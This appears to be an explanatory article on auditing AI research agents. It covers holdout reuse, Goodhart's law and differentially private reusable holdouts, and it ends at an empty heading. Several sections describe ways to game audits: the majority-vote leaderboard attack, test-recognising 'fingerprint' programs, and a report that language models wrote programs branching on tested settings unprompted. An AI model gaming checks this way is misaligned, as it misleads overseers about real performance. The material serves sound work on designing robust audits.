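# Research Agents, Known Audit Protocols and the Reusable Holdout

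## Research agents, audits and holdout data

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and reports experiments with little human help. It usually consists of a large language model with tools for editing code, submitting jobs to a computing cluster and reading the results. Most such systems do machine learning research, where an experiment is a program and a finding is often a single number. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as an agent if it picks the next step in at least one stage of the research.

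Research agents produce claims faster than people can check them. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that as generating research becomes easy, auditing it becomes the bottleneck. The natural response is to automate the audit too, by writing a fixed list of checks, called an audit protocol, and having software apply it to every claim.

### One cycle of research

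*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) presents its agent's working cycle as a 14-line algorithm. The agent reads its research log, proposes one change with a written reason, edits the code, records what it is about to try and submits a single training run. When the run ends, it compares the main metric with that of the current best version. If the metric is higher, the agent commits the change, and the next experiment starts from there. If not, it reverts the change and tries something else. Over about ten weeks and 2,400 hours of GPU time, the agent ran roughly a hundred experiments on the design of an image-recognition network.

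The loop runs much faster on small problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AutoResearch, a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that alternates edits with short runs of, for example, five minutes on one GPU. At that pace, one machine finishes 288 experiments a day and a thousand in about three and a half days.

The keep-or-discard step is a form of selection, which means keeping, copying or building on whatever scores best. Selection can act on the changes within one agent's run or on whole agents, as when a laboratory runs fifty of them and copies the setup whose results most often pass the audit. The audit may well influence selection more than the score does. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) examines runs in which almost every serious candidate scored within noise of the baseline, so the choice had to be based on the audit.

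### What an audit checks

Most of the checks are older than research agents. They come from "reality check" studies, in which researchers rerun a field's published methods under equal conditions to measure how much of the reported progress remains. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) did this for metric learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a network to place similar items close together. Papers in the field had often reported more than double the performance of decade-old methods.

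Much of that gain came from unequal comparisons. Some new methods ran on a stronger pretrained network than the methods they were compared with. On a standard set of bird photographs, one popular network scored 41.1% and another 48.7% before any metric learning began. Many papers also copied low scores for the old methods from earlier papers instead of running them properly. Some of those scores apparently came from a 2016 implementation that used only a small part of the available training pairs and set one parameter about ten times too high. Most papers gave no confidence intervals, and most tuned their methods directly on the test set.

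Musgrave and colleagues then gave every method the same network and 50 rounds of automated tuning, scoring each round by four-fold cross-validation on half of the classes. They kept the other half for testing and averaged ten training runs per method. The steep rise in accuracy almost disappeared. A method from 2006 had the best top-match precision on the bird photographs, at 68.1%, though newer methods still led by three or four points on the two other datasets.

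An automated audit of a machine-learning claim applies much the same remedies. The auditor first asks for baselines tuned as thoroughly as the new method, because a poorly tuned baseline makes any new method look good. The auditor also asks for runs with several seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), because one lucky run can look like an improvement. The rules for agents in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) require at least three seeds and forbid choosing seeds, data splits or stopping points after seeing results.

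Leakage checks detect test information that has reached training or tuning. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a synthetic dataset. A method that hasn't seen the test labels can then expect at most 80% or 70% accuracy, so a score well above that limit would indicate a leak. They found no leak in either of the two research systems they tested.

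Re-execution means running the experiment again, or at least proving that it ran. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce the claims of published papers, the auditor traces every number to the command that produced it and treats missing evidence as failure. *ReproBridge* (2026) adds timestamps and file hashes, which show whether the script under inspection is the one that produced the result. Most of the argument about audits concerns the last check on the list, a test on unseen data.

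Some checks need only ordinary code and others need judgement. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, planted faults in reported results and tested both kinds of check. Code that compared each number with its source flagged all 49 reports whose figures disagreed with their own files, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. A language-model auditor flagged 23 of those 25. The auditor did much worse on general-purpose programs, where eight readings caught 30% of the defective ones and also flagged 16% of the correct ones.

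*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) combines such checks in a working system. One stage inspects the evaluation code, and a later one decides which claims the results support. Finally, a reviewer with no memory of the project compares the paper with the raw files, looking for errors such as reporting only the best seed. These checks depend on what the auditor can read. When Luo and colleagues gave a language model only the finished paper, it detected methodological faults with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. Adding logs and code raised accuracy to 74%. Yet of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83% released code but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

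### Holdouts and queries

A holdout is data that researchers keep back from development and use to test a claim. What they want to know is population performance, the average performance over the whole distribution from which the holdout came. In the notation of Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, a system A earns a score s(A, W) between 0 and 1 on a task W drawn from a distribution Q, and its population performance is the expected score:

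V(A) = E[s(A, W)]

V(A) is not directly observable, but the average score on a holdout of n tasks is an estimate of it. A query is any question put to the holdout, such as a request for a given model's score.

The holdout estimate is valid if the model is independent of the holdout, as *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains. Testing many models on the same holdout and reporting only the best is a well-known way to lose that independence. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the problem with a cartoon about jelly beans. If you test enough colors for a link with acne, one will eventually pass the usual test of statistical significance.

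A method that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions with balanced answers has a population performance of exactly 50%. On a holdout of 1,000 such questions, the standard deviation of its score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points, so a single guesser reaches 55% less than once in a thousand tries. If 1,000 independent guessers are tested, the best score will be higher. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which here is a little over 5 points. The best guesser therefore scores about 55%, but would fall back to 50% on fresh questions.

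| Worthless methods tested | Expected best score, 1,000 questions | Expected best score, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 51.6% |

Nothing in this example is adaptive, since all thousand methods could have been fixed before anyone drew the holdout. Statisticians have a standard correction for this case. An ordinary test at the 5% level would accept any score above about 52.6%, and about 50 of the thousand guessers would pass it. Dividing the 5% by the number of methods raises the threshold to about 56%, and the chance that even one guesser passes is then at most about 5%.

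Research agents violate the assumption behind that correction, because each new proposal depends on the results of earlier ones. The resulting gap between holdout score and population performance is called adaptive overfitting. Sun and colleagues studied a live loop, where chance selection and adaptation both occur. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. Under the simplest rule they tried, the loop kept whichever change gained most on a fixed holdout of 2,000 examples. They then scored every accepted change on 50,000 examples that the loop had never used. Over 30 runs, 75 of the accepted changes, nearly a fifth, were false promotions, meaning that population performance had not improved.

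The effect on the end result was small, though. The final systems were about 7 points better than the starting one, and the holdout overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. A holdout of 10,000 examples cut the overstatement to 0.15 points but still let 71 false promotions through. So a loop can improve the system even when many of the findings it reports are wrong, which matters a lot if people want the findings themselves.

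### Gaming without intent

Gaming a check means passing it without having the quality it is meant to detect. The guesser with 55% has gamed its test in this sense, even though it has no intentions, because selection produced its score.

The same thing happens in larger systems. In both research systems that Luo and colleagues studied, the built-in mechanism for selecting which experiments to report had access to test scores, and it favored experiments with strong test results even where the training or validation results were weak. They found no evidence that either system misused metrics deliberately, but a scientist who knowingly selected results this way would be p-hacking, that is, trying analyses until one looks significant.

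Safdar and Saadeldin reached a similar conclusion about their agent's habit of proposing small, safe changes. They attributed the habit mainly to the commit-or-discard rule, which keeps only changes that improve the result, and only partly to the model's caution after bold failures and its attachment to familiar literature. They studied a single run on a single problem, so the split between rule and model is tentative. Separate experiments examine whether agents also cheat in ways that look deliberate.

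### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the popular version as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They prove that the harm depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. In the weak form of the law, pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, while in the strong form, which long-tailed discrepancies favor, it harms the goal.

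*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, any of which can impair an audit of machine-learning claims.

The regressional variant is the general form of the best-of-1,000 effect. If a measure equals the goal plus noise, selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. Suppose the true gains from an agent's changes are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the audit measures them with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. A change that measures 2 points better is then only 0.4 points better on average. Using more seeds reduces the error, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that some of the effect remains with any inexact measure.

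Extremal effects appear when selection pushes a measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A good example from metric learning is Recall@1, which measures only whether the single closest match is correct. Musgrave and colleagues compare a system that finds one of ten correct matches with a system that finds all ten. If the top match is correct, both score 100% on Recall@1, but they score 10% and 100% on a stricter measure. An audit that relied on Recall@1 could not distinguish the two systems once both had reached the ceiling.

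In the causal variant, whoever runs the audit breaks the link by intervening. Suppose careful papers tend to include error bars, so a laboratory makes them a condition of passing. Soon every report has them, including the careless ones, and they are only weak evidence of care.

The adversarial variant requires an agent with goals of its own. If an audit retunes every baseline over a published range of settings, an agent rewarded for passing could pick a task on which the baseline's best settings lie outside that range. The audit would then certify an unfair comparison as fair. The adversarial variant also includes deliberate attacks on a holdout through a carefully chosen sequence of queries.

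Only the adversarial variant requires an opponent. Ordinary selection produces regressional and extremal effects, so both would remain if an innocent agent replaced a scheming one.

### Five views of the remedy

If selection by a fixed, public audit favors whatever passes, the audit may come to measure little besides the ability to pass it. There are five competing views on what to do about this.

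Supporters of the reusable holdout would let agents query the same data many times, but only through a mechanism that limits what the answers reveal. The mechanism is built on differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Others would return only one bit, telling the agent whether its submission passed or beat the current best. Skeptics see less need for special protection because reused test sets have often been more reliable in practice than worst-case theory predicts. Advocates of secret and randomized checks want to keep agents from seeing or choosing the items on which the audit will test them. Defenders of open audits would publish the data, code and procedure because outsiders need to see an audit to repeat or correct it.

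## The case that a fixed, public audit stops measuring

The strongest argument against a fixed, public audit is that repeatedly using the same checks on the same data to decide what survives undermines the audit. This can happen even if the agent is honest and every check was sensible when the auditor published it.

A solution's score can differ from its true performance for three reasons. First, selecting the highest scores favors lucky results, which inflates scores even if the auditor draws fresh data every round. Second, answers from the holdout leak information about its items, and later proposals can use that information. This happens only if the auditor reuses the data. Third, a solution can have knowledge of the procedure built into it, such as which settings the auditor will test. This requires only that someone can predict the procedure, and a published protocol makes that easy.

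### Luck

Sun and colleagues distinguish luck in picking the best of several candidates within a round from luck that accumulates over many rounds. Standard corrections for multiple tests deal with both.

Luck probably explains nearly all the false promotions in their experiment, because they almost disappeared under significance tests that don't correct for leakage. The simplest rule made 75 false promotions. A rule that also required each change to pass an ordinary significance test at the 5% level made four. A third rule, which divided the 5% among all 1,600 comparisons that a run could contain, made none. It still made none on the larger holdout of 10,000 examples, where it accepted about 195 changes. The language model got its feedback from a separate development set, so the holdout had few ways to influence its proposals.

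Luck may also explain a decline that earlier researchers had blamed on overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran research agents on 30 data-science contests from Kaggle. When the agents chose their own data splits and reported their own scores, their average standing against human competitors was no better after 72 hours than after 24, at about the 56th percentile. When the researchers fixed the splits, hid the labels and did the scoring themselves, the same system rose from the 72nd percentile at 24 hours to the 76th at 72 hours.

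Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared picking the final solution using the data that the search had optimized against with picking it using unseen data. The results were almost the same, which would be odd if the agents had overfitted the search data. They concluded that lucky splits and faulty evaluations had misled the earlier searches.

### The majority-vote attack

Leakage can do far more damage than luck with the same number of queries. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards, where competitors submit predicted labels and see their scores on a holdout. The attacker needs no model and never looks at the data.

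Suppose the holdout has 1,000 yes-or-no items. The attacker submits 400 labelings, each made by tossing a coin for every item. Their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Whenever a labeling scores below 50%, the attacker flips all its labels, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. The final submission gives each item its most common label across the 400 resulting labelings.

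The apparent accuracy of that final submission follows from three steps:

1. The average distance of a score from 50% is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations. That is 1.26 points here, so after the flips an average labeling is right on 51.26% of the holdout.
2. On any one item, each of the 400 votes is therefore right with probability 0.5126. The expected number of right votes is about 205, with a standard deviation of √400 / 2 = 10.
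3. The majority is right if more than 200 votes are right. Since 200 is half a standard deviation below the expected number, this happens about 69% of the time.

The leaderboard would show 69%, but the true accuracy would still be 50%, because the answers revealed nothing about items outside the holdout, where the votes are random guesses. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted toward the public score. The public score improved steadily while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%. Their version discards the labelings that score below 50% instead of flipping them, which would leave about 200 votes in the example above and an apparent accuracy of about 64%.

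For k queries and n items, the same steps give an apparent accuracy of Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. While k is well below n, this is close to

1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n)

so the false gain grows with the square root of queries over items. The best single labeling gains much less, because pure luck grows only with √(log k / n). Doubling the false gain from a majority vote takes about four times as many queries. Doubling the gain from luck takes roughly the fourth power of the original number.

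| Queries | Best single labeling, 1,000 items | Majority vote, 1,000 items | Majority vote, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% | 53% |
| 400 | 54.7% | 69% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 55.7% | 94% | 69% |

The attacker could write down all 400 random labelings in advance, so only the final submission, the majority vote, has to depend on the answers. That is enough to defeat the usual correction for multiple tests. For 401 tests on 1,000 items, the correction sets the pass mark at about 56%, and the majority vote scores well above that.

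Rounding the scores doesn't help much either. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as the answers are accurate to within 1/√n, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 items. Kaggle rounds to five decimal places, which would begin to matter only on a holdout of more than ten billion items. The attacker uses just one bit of each answer, whether the score was above or below 50%.

### How far leaked answers can mislead

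The majority vote is one attack, but an auditor wants a limit that covers every possible strategy. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) derives such a limit from a simple model of the research loop and checks the argument with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs.

In the model, an auditor holds N test configurations drawn independently from some distribution. A configuration is a complete test condition, such as a problem size together with its input data. Running a candidate program c on a configuration ξ gives a payoff Y(c, ξ) between a and b. The population score J(c) is the program's expected payoff over the distribution, and the measured score is its average payoff over the auditor's N configurations. In each round, the agent proposes a candidate, using the earlier answers in any way, and the auditor replies with one of a finite set of answers.

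Let k be the length of the transcript in bits. A loop that reveals only whether it kept each change gives away one bit per round, so ten rounds give k = 10. Gallego proves that, with probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its population score by more than

r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

Here B = b − a is the range of possible scores, β is the risk of error that the auditor accepts, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the auditor subtracts r from a measured score, the population score will probably be at least as high as the result, whatever the agent was trying to do.

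The proof depends on the fact that an agent's proposals can vary only as much as the answers do. Once the outcomes of any coin tosses the agent makes are fixed, its first candidate is settled, and each later one depends only on the answers before it. The possibilities form a tree in which each node is a possible history of answers, together with the candidate the agent would propose after it. The whole tree is fixed before the auditor draws any test configurations, so every candidate in it is independent of them. Only the agent's path through the tree depends on the data.

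With k bits of answers, the tree and the starting program contain at most 2^(k+1) candidates. For any one candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an overestimate larger than r to exp(−2Nr²/B²). Multiplying this by 2^(k+1) and setting the product equal to β gives the formula for r. The proof thus treats adaptive research as ordinary multiple testing in which the number of tests doubles with each bit.

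The guarantee is often too weak to use. Gallego considers ten rounds with one-bit answers, three test configurations and β = 0.05. The margin is then r = B√((11 × 0.693 + 3.00)/6), or about 1.33B, which guarantees nothing because no score can be wrong by more than the full range B. Certifying the same search to within a tenth of the range would take about 530 test configurations. If each answer consists of three 64-bit numbers instead of one bit, the transcript grows to 1,920 bits and the requirement rises to about 67,000 configurations.

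Much of the problem in the first case is that three configurations are too few. Even for one candidate chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.71B with three configurations, and reducing it to 0.1B takes about 150 configurations. If ten bits leak, that number rises to 530, and every further bit adds about 35. A research agent that collects a thousand one-bit answers, which would take a few days at AutoResearch's pace, would leave a margin of about 19 points on a holdout of 10,000 items.

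### Solutions that recognize the test

Gallego shows that this bound at least grows at the right rate, although a bound that covers every strategy might be far too pessimistic. The result relies on an assumption the paper calls richness, which is that programs can recognize the kind of configuration they are running on and behave differently on each kind. Formally, a function called a fingerprint sorts the configurations into m equally likely cells. For any choice of cells, some program scores σ above a base score on some of them, σ below it on others, and exactly the base score on the rest.

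An agent with such programs can inflate its score using only one-bit comparisons. It groups the cells into pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that does better on one cell and worse on the other, and learns whether this program scores at least as well as the base program. The answer shows which cell happens to contain more of the auditor's configurations. After m/2 comparisons, the agent writes a final program that does better on the fuller cell of each pair and worse on the emptier one.

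Over the whole distribution the gains and losses cancel exactly, so the final program is no better than the base program. Its measured score is nevertheless higher, on average by at least

(σ/8)√(m/N)

as long as there are at least four configurations per cell. Each comparison reveals one bit, so k = m/2 and the inflation grows with √(k/N), just as the upper bound does. With 48 configurations, 12 cells and the largest possible σ, six bits guarantee an average inflation of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Gallego's simulation gave 14 points. The upper bound for the same case is about 29 points at 95% confidence, so it is loose by a factor of two, which is not a lot for a result that covers every strategy.

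The majority vote exploits much the same weakness. A list of labels can treat every item separately, so each item is in effect its own cell. Programs can usually do something similar, because they have to read settings such as the problem size from the test software in order to run. In Gallego's experiments, language models wrote programs that branched on the tested settings, even though nobody had asked the models to cheat.

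This way of cheating becomes much harder when nobody can list the possible test conditions. Suppose a program can name at most L conditions, as in a branch that runs only when the problem size is 4,096, and treats all other conditions alike. Let μ be the probability of the likeliest single condition. Gallego proves that the expected inflation is then at most

2σL√(μ/N)

however the agent uses the answers. Each named branch is a bet that the auditor will draw that condition. If the auditor draws from a huge number of conditions, all about equally likely, almost every bet is wasted, and fingerprinting by identity is starved of anything to exploit.

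Gallego illustrates the difference with a cryptographic routine that does arithmetic with a modulus, a number taken from a short public list of standard values. A few branches cover the whole list, so a test on an unseen modulus mostly measures whether the model knows the standards. The auditor could instead vary the problem size over about 100,000 values. With 2,048 configurations and up to 128 named sizes, the inflation is then at most 0.018σ. If the agent can enumerate the conditions, it is guaranteed to gain at least 0.031σ with 128 cells, and it gained about 0.14σ in simulation.

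The theorem covers only programs that name individual conditions. A program can also test for a range, such as all sizes below 10,000, and ranges can divide even a huge set of conditions into equally likely cells. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely conditions and 50 bits of answers, an attack using ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as one using names. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that suit the statistics of the tested data. So a long list of possible conditions stops an agent from looking up the test, but still lets it specialize in these other ways. If a protocol publishes its three datasets and five random seeds, the agent can look up the test too.

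### From real gains to audit-specific ones

Research agents still make real improvements under such audits, especially early in a search, when they are large and easy to find. Later improvements are small, while the measurement error stays the same size.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law therefore grows stronger as the search goes on. If true gains and measurement errors are normally distributed with standard deviations s and e, the expected true gain is a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the measured gain. With e at 1 point, that fraction falls from 80% when s is 2 points to 20% at 0.5 points and 1% at 0.1 points. An audit that identifies good changes in the first week can be selecting mostly noise by the tenth, even if the audit itself hasn't changed.

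*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* describes another problem near a strong baseline, where a candidate can raise the average score by helping on easy cases while failing on hard ones. Because the gain isn't due to luck, repeating the test would give the same high average, and only a breakdown by type of case would expose the failures.

Late selection may be useless, as in the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful, as in the strong form. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish the two by examining how the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring fraction of candidates changes as selection becomes stricter. If the discrepancy between measure and goal is normally distributed, the correlation falls toward zero extremely slowly. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge discrepancies are rare but not negligible, the correlation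 becomes negative and stricter selection gives worse results on the goal.

By their rough rules, a measure that has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal before any selection remains useful even for picking the best one in 50 billion, provided the discrepancy between the two is normal. If the discrepancy is long-tailed, keeping fewer than the best 14% may be counterproductive.

These results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and finds the same kind of effect when the goal and the discrepancy both have light-tailed distributions. It also gives an example with a long-tailed discrepancy in which too much selection does harm.

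This suggests that luck is a milder problem for an audit than bugs or fingerprinting. Sampling error in an average over many items is close to normally distributed. A bug in the evaluation code or a successful fingerprint is rare but can raise a score hugely, and strict selection is very effective at picking out such cases. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw bugs that produced perfect validation scores and ruined the rest of the search.

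Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, observed the whole sequence in a biological problem. Agents wrote programs to find short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. The search scored each program on 15 synthetic cases, and Smith later tested saved programs on 53 cases from real genomes, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one run, an early program scored 0.816 on the real cases, and a program from the middle of the run scored 0.844. A late program, highly optimized for the synthetic cases, scored only 0.699. This was the study's steepest fall of its kind, but the best version of the loop still reached 0.874.

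The failure also occurred without repeated rounds. Smith collected 114 programs, each written by an agent in a single attempt. Among most of them, synthetic and real scores rose together, but the program with the best synthetic score did badly on the real cases. Larger samples from this pool were more likely to include that program, so choosing the top synthetic scorer from a larger sample gave worse real scores on average. A second pool of 83 programs had no such outlier, and larger samples from it only improved the results. These findings fit the theory about tails well, although they rest on one bad program. The synthetic cases also differ in kind from the real ones, so reusing data doesn't fully explain the gap between synthetic and real scores.

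The early real gains can be missing if the test is very small. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent tried 34 methods and saw how well each predicted the scores of six known models. The prediction error on those six fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One extra model is weak evidence about the exact size of the gap, but the search clearly fitted the six models without improving predictions for the seventh.

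Choosing among whole agents can also reward gaming. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compared four agent setups on software that detects and segments passages in recordings of Quran recitation. It concludes that reporting only a single score will systematically favor whichever agent is more prone to gaming it. But the winning program, written in a one-hour unattended run, was also about ten times better on held-out data than the production system it replaced.

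### Ordinary and worst-case assumptions

Much of the case rests on ordinary conditions, which are enough to make many late findings false. Any finite holdout has sampling error, any loop that keeps high-scoring results will keep some that scored well by luck, and real improvements usually become harder to find as the search continues.

The claim that leakage destroys an audit needs more support than an upper bound. Gallego's bound assumes only independent test configurations, bounded scores and a finite set of answers, but it limits the possible damage and does not predict the actual damage. Sun and colleagues' simplest loop chose among up to nine options in each of 200 rounds, which comes to at most about 634 bits. If the loop revealed nothing else, the bound for 2,000 examples allows an overstatement of about 33 points, but the actual overstatement was 0.43 points.

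The attacks that come near the bound don't resemble normal research. A majority-vote attacker submits hundreds of random labelings, and each reveals something new about the holdout. A research agent normally proposes plausible variations on a working model, and these make many of the same mistakes, so their scores reveal much less. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) found reliable overfitting only when agents had the validation data and were told to maximize the score by any means.

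Yes-or-no labels are also the worst case. Feldman and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that with m possible labels, the largest false gain shrinks by a factor of about √m, apart from logarithmic terms, as long as there are far fewer queries than test items. On a test with 100 categories, an attacker could gain only about a tenth as much.

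How long agents will stay this far from the worst case is uncertain. Selection favors agents whose queries happen to reveal more or whose programs happen to recognize the test, and as experiments get cheaper, every agent can make more queries. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found almost no true overfitting in their own system but warn that it may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

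## The case for a reusable holdout built on differential privacy

Nobody knows how long research agents will stay far from the worst case, so an auditor may want a holdout that stays valid whatever the agent does. Supporters of the reusable holdout would let the agent work freely on its own training data but send every question about the holdout through a differentially private program, called a mechanism.

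The older remedies either need a lot of data or rule out adaptive analysis. The textbook advice is to use fresh data for every analysis that depends on an earlier one. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that this divides the data available to each analysis by the number of analyses. An agent that asks a thousand questions of 10,000 items would have ten items for each question. Preregistration, in which researchers fix the whole analysis in advance, is safe, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that chooses each experiment based on the last one.

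A reusable holdout also suits an audit whose rules are public, because its guarantee covers every strategy, including those of an agent that has read the mechanism's code and knows its settings. In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) even let the opponent choose the population from which the holdout is drawn. Only the holdout records and the mechanism's random numbers must stay secret.

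### Differential privacy

Computer scientists developed differential privacy so that people could publish statistics about a group without exposing any member's record. Take two datasets, S and S′, that differ in exactly one record. A randomized mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O]

When ε is 0.1, replacing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by about 10% at most. The weaker (ε, δ) version adds a small allowance to the right-hand side:

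Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

A typical δ might be one in a million.

An ordinary holdout score isn't differentially private for any ε. If one answer out of 1,000 changes from wrong to right, the score moves from 0.700 to 0.701, so the output 0.700 goes from certain to impossible. The usual fix is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where b is its scale. Changing one record moves an average of n scores, each between 0 and 1, by at most 1/n. That shift changes the density of the noisy answer by a factor of at most e^(1/(nb)), so the answer is differentially private with ε = 1/(nb).

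With 1,000 items and b = 0.01, ε is 0.1. The noise then has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, slightly less than the 1.6 points of sampling error already present in a score near 50%.

Statisticians already knew that stable algorithms, whose results change little when one record changes, tend not to overfit. But the older kinds of stability could disappear when someone ran several stable algorithms in sequence. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) attributes differential privacy's usefulness here to two properties that let a designer build a long interaction from small private steps.

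One is closure under post-processing. Any computation on a private output is just as private as the output itself, provided the computation has no other access to the data. The other is composition. If a mechanism gives m answers, each ε-private, the whole transcript is mε-private, even when every question depends on the earlier answers. A sharper rule in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* accepts a small δ and gives a total of

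ε√(2m ln(1/δ)) + mε(e^ε − 1)

For a thousand answers at ε = 0.001 each, simple addition gives a total ε of 1, while the sharper rule gives about 0.17 when δ is one in a million.

### From privacy to validity

An auditor usually does not know how an agent picks its next experiment, and post-processing means the auditor does not need to. The agent computes its next proposal from the mechanism's answers and from training data independent of the holdout, so the proposal is also a differentially private function of the holdout. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the agent and mechanism together as one private algorithm that takes a holdout as input and outputs a model.

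Such an algorithm cannot, on average, choose a model that fits the quirks of the holdout. Bassily and colleagues prove this by swapping one record:

1. Pick any item x in the holdout and draw a new item x′ from the same population.
2. Imagine running the whole interaction again with x′ in place of x. Privacy ensures that the probability of ending with any particular set of models changes by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ.
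3. In the imagined run, x had no influence on the choice of model, so it is a fresh test item. The model's expected score on x equals its expected population performance.
4. In the real run, the expected score on x can therefore exceed the expected population performance only by the factor e^ε, plus δ. The same holds for every other item, and a similar argument covers scores that are too low.

Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the average gap between holdout score and population performance is at most

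e^ε − 1 + δ

or about 5 points when ε is 0.05 and δ is negligible. This limit holds for the majority-vote attack too.

A bound on the average is too weak for an auditor who has to rule on individual claims. A stronger result, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, state for the case δ = 0, limits the chance of a large gap:

Pr[|holdout score − population performance| > ε] ≤ 6e^(−ε²n)

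If the holdout has 10,000 items and the whole interaction is differentially private with ε = 0.03, the probability that a chosen model's holdout score is off by more than 3 points is at most 0.07%.

The mechanism's answer also contains noise. If the answer is within α of the holdout score, and the holdout score is within ε of population performance, the answer is within α + ε of population performance. Less noise makes α smaller but ε larger. An exact answer has α = 0 but provides no privacy, while a mechanism that always answered 0.5 would be perfectly private but give no information about the holdout score. The designer looks for a setting between these extremes that makes α + ε small.

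Bassily and colleagues improved the theorem for (ε, δ) privacy by allowing a much larger δ. For k queries, error α and failure probability β, the original proof needed δ to be about (β/k)^(1/α), which is about 10^−86 for a thousand queries with α and β both at 0.05. The new proof needs a δ of only about αβ, which is 0.0025 in the same case. Both figures leave out constant factors.

Their proof considers about 1/β runs of the mechanism on independent holdouts. A monitor with access to the true population selects the query with the largest error across all runs. Because the monitor only processes private outputs, it is private too, and a version of the swapping argument limits the error it can find. If large errors were common in single runs, the monitor would nearly always find one, so they must be rare. The result also covers any statistic that one record can change by at most 1/n, and it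 reduces the data needed for k noisy answers from about √k/α^2.5 to √k/α².

### Max-information

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* connects privacy with the counting argument that Gallego later applied to research loops. The link is a quantity called max-information. For a random holdout S and a transcript Y, it is the smallest k such that, for every possible holdout s and transcript y,

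Pr[S = s | Y = y] ≤ 2^k · Pr[S = s]

Reading the transcript can therefore multiply the probability of any particular holdout by at most 2^k.

The same factor, 2^k, limits overfitting. Suppose that, for any model fixed in advance, the chance that its holdout score exceeds its true performance by a given margin is at most p. For a model chosen after reading the transcript, the chance is at most 2^k · p. Approximate max-information excludes events of total probability β, and the bound becomes 2^k · p + β.

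An ε-private transcript has max-information of at most εn log₂ e, whatever the distribution of the data. If the records are independent draws, its approximate max-information is at most

log₂ e · (ε²n/2 + ε√(n ln(2/β)/2))

which is often far smaller. With 10,000 items, ε = 0.01 and β at one in a million, the general limit is 144 bits and the one for independent draws is 4.6 bits. On a holdout of that size, the score of a model fixed in advance is at least 2.63 points too high with a probability of at most one in a million. If an agent chooses the model through the private mechanism, the probability is still only about 25 in a million.

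A transcript with few possible values also has low max-information, because b bits of answers give at most b + log₂(1/β). An auditor can therefore mix noisy scores with short replies in one transcript and add their max-information bounds. The privacy bounds used in this sum require pure differential privacy (δ = 0).

### How Thresholdout works

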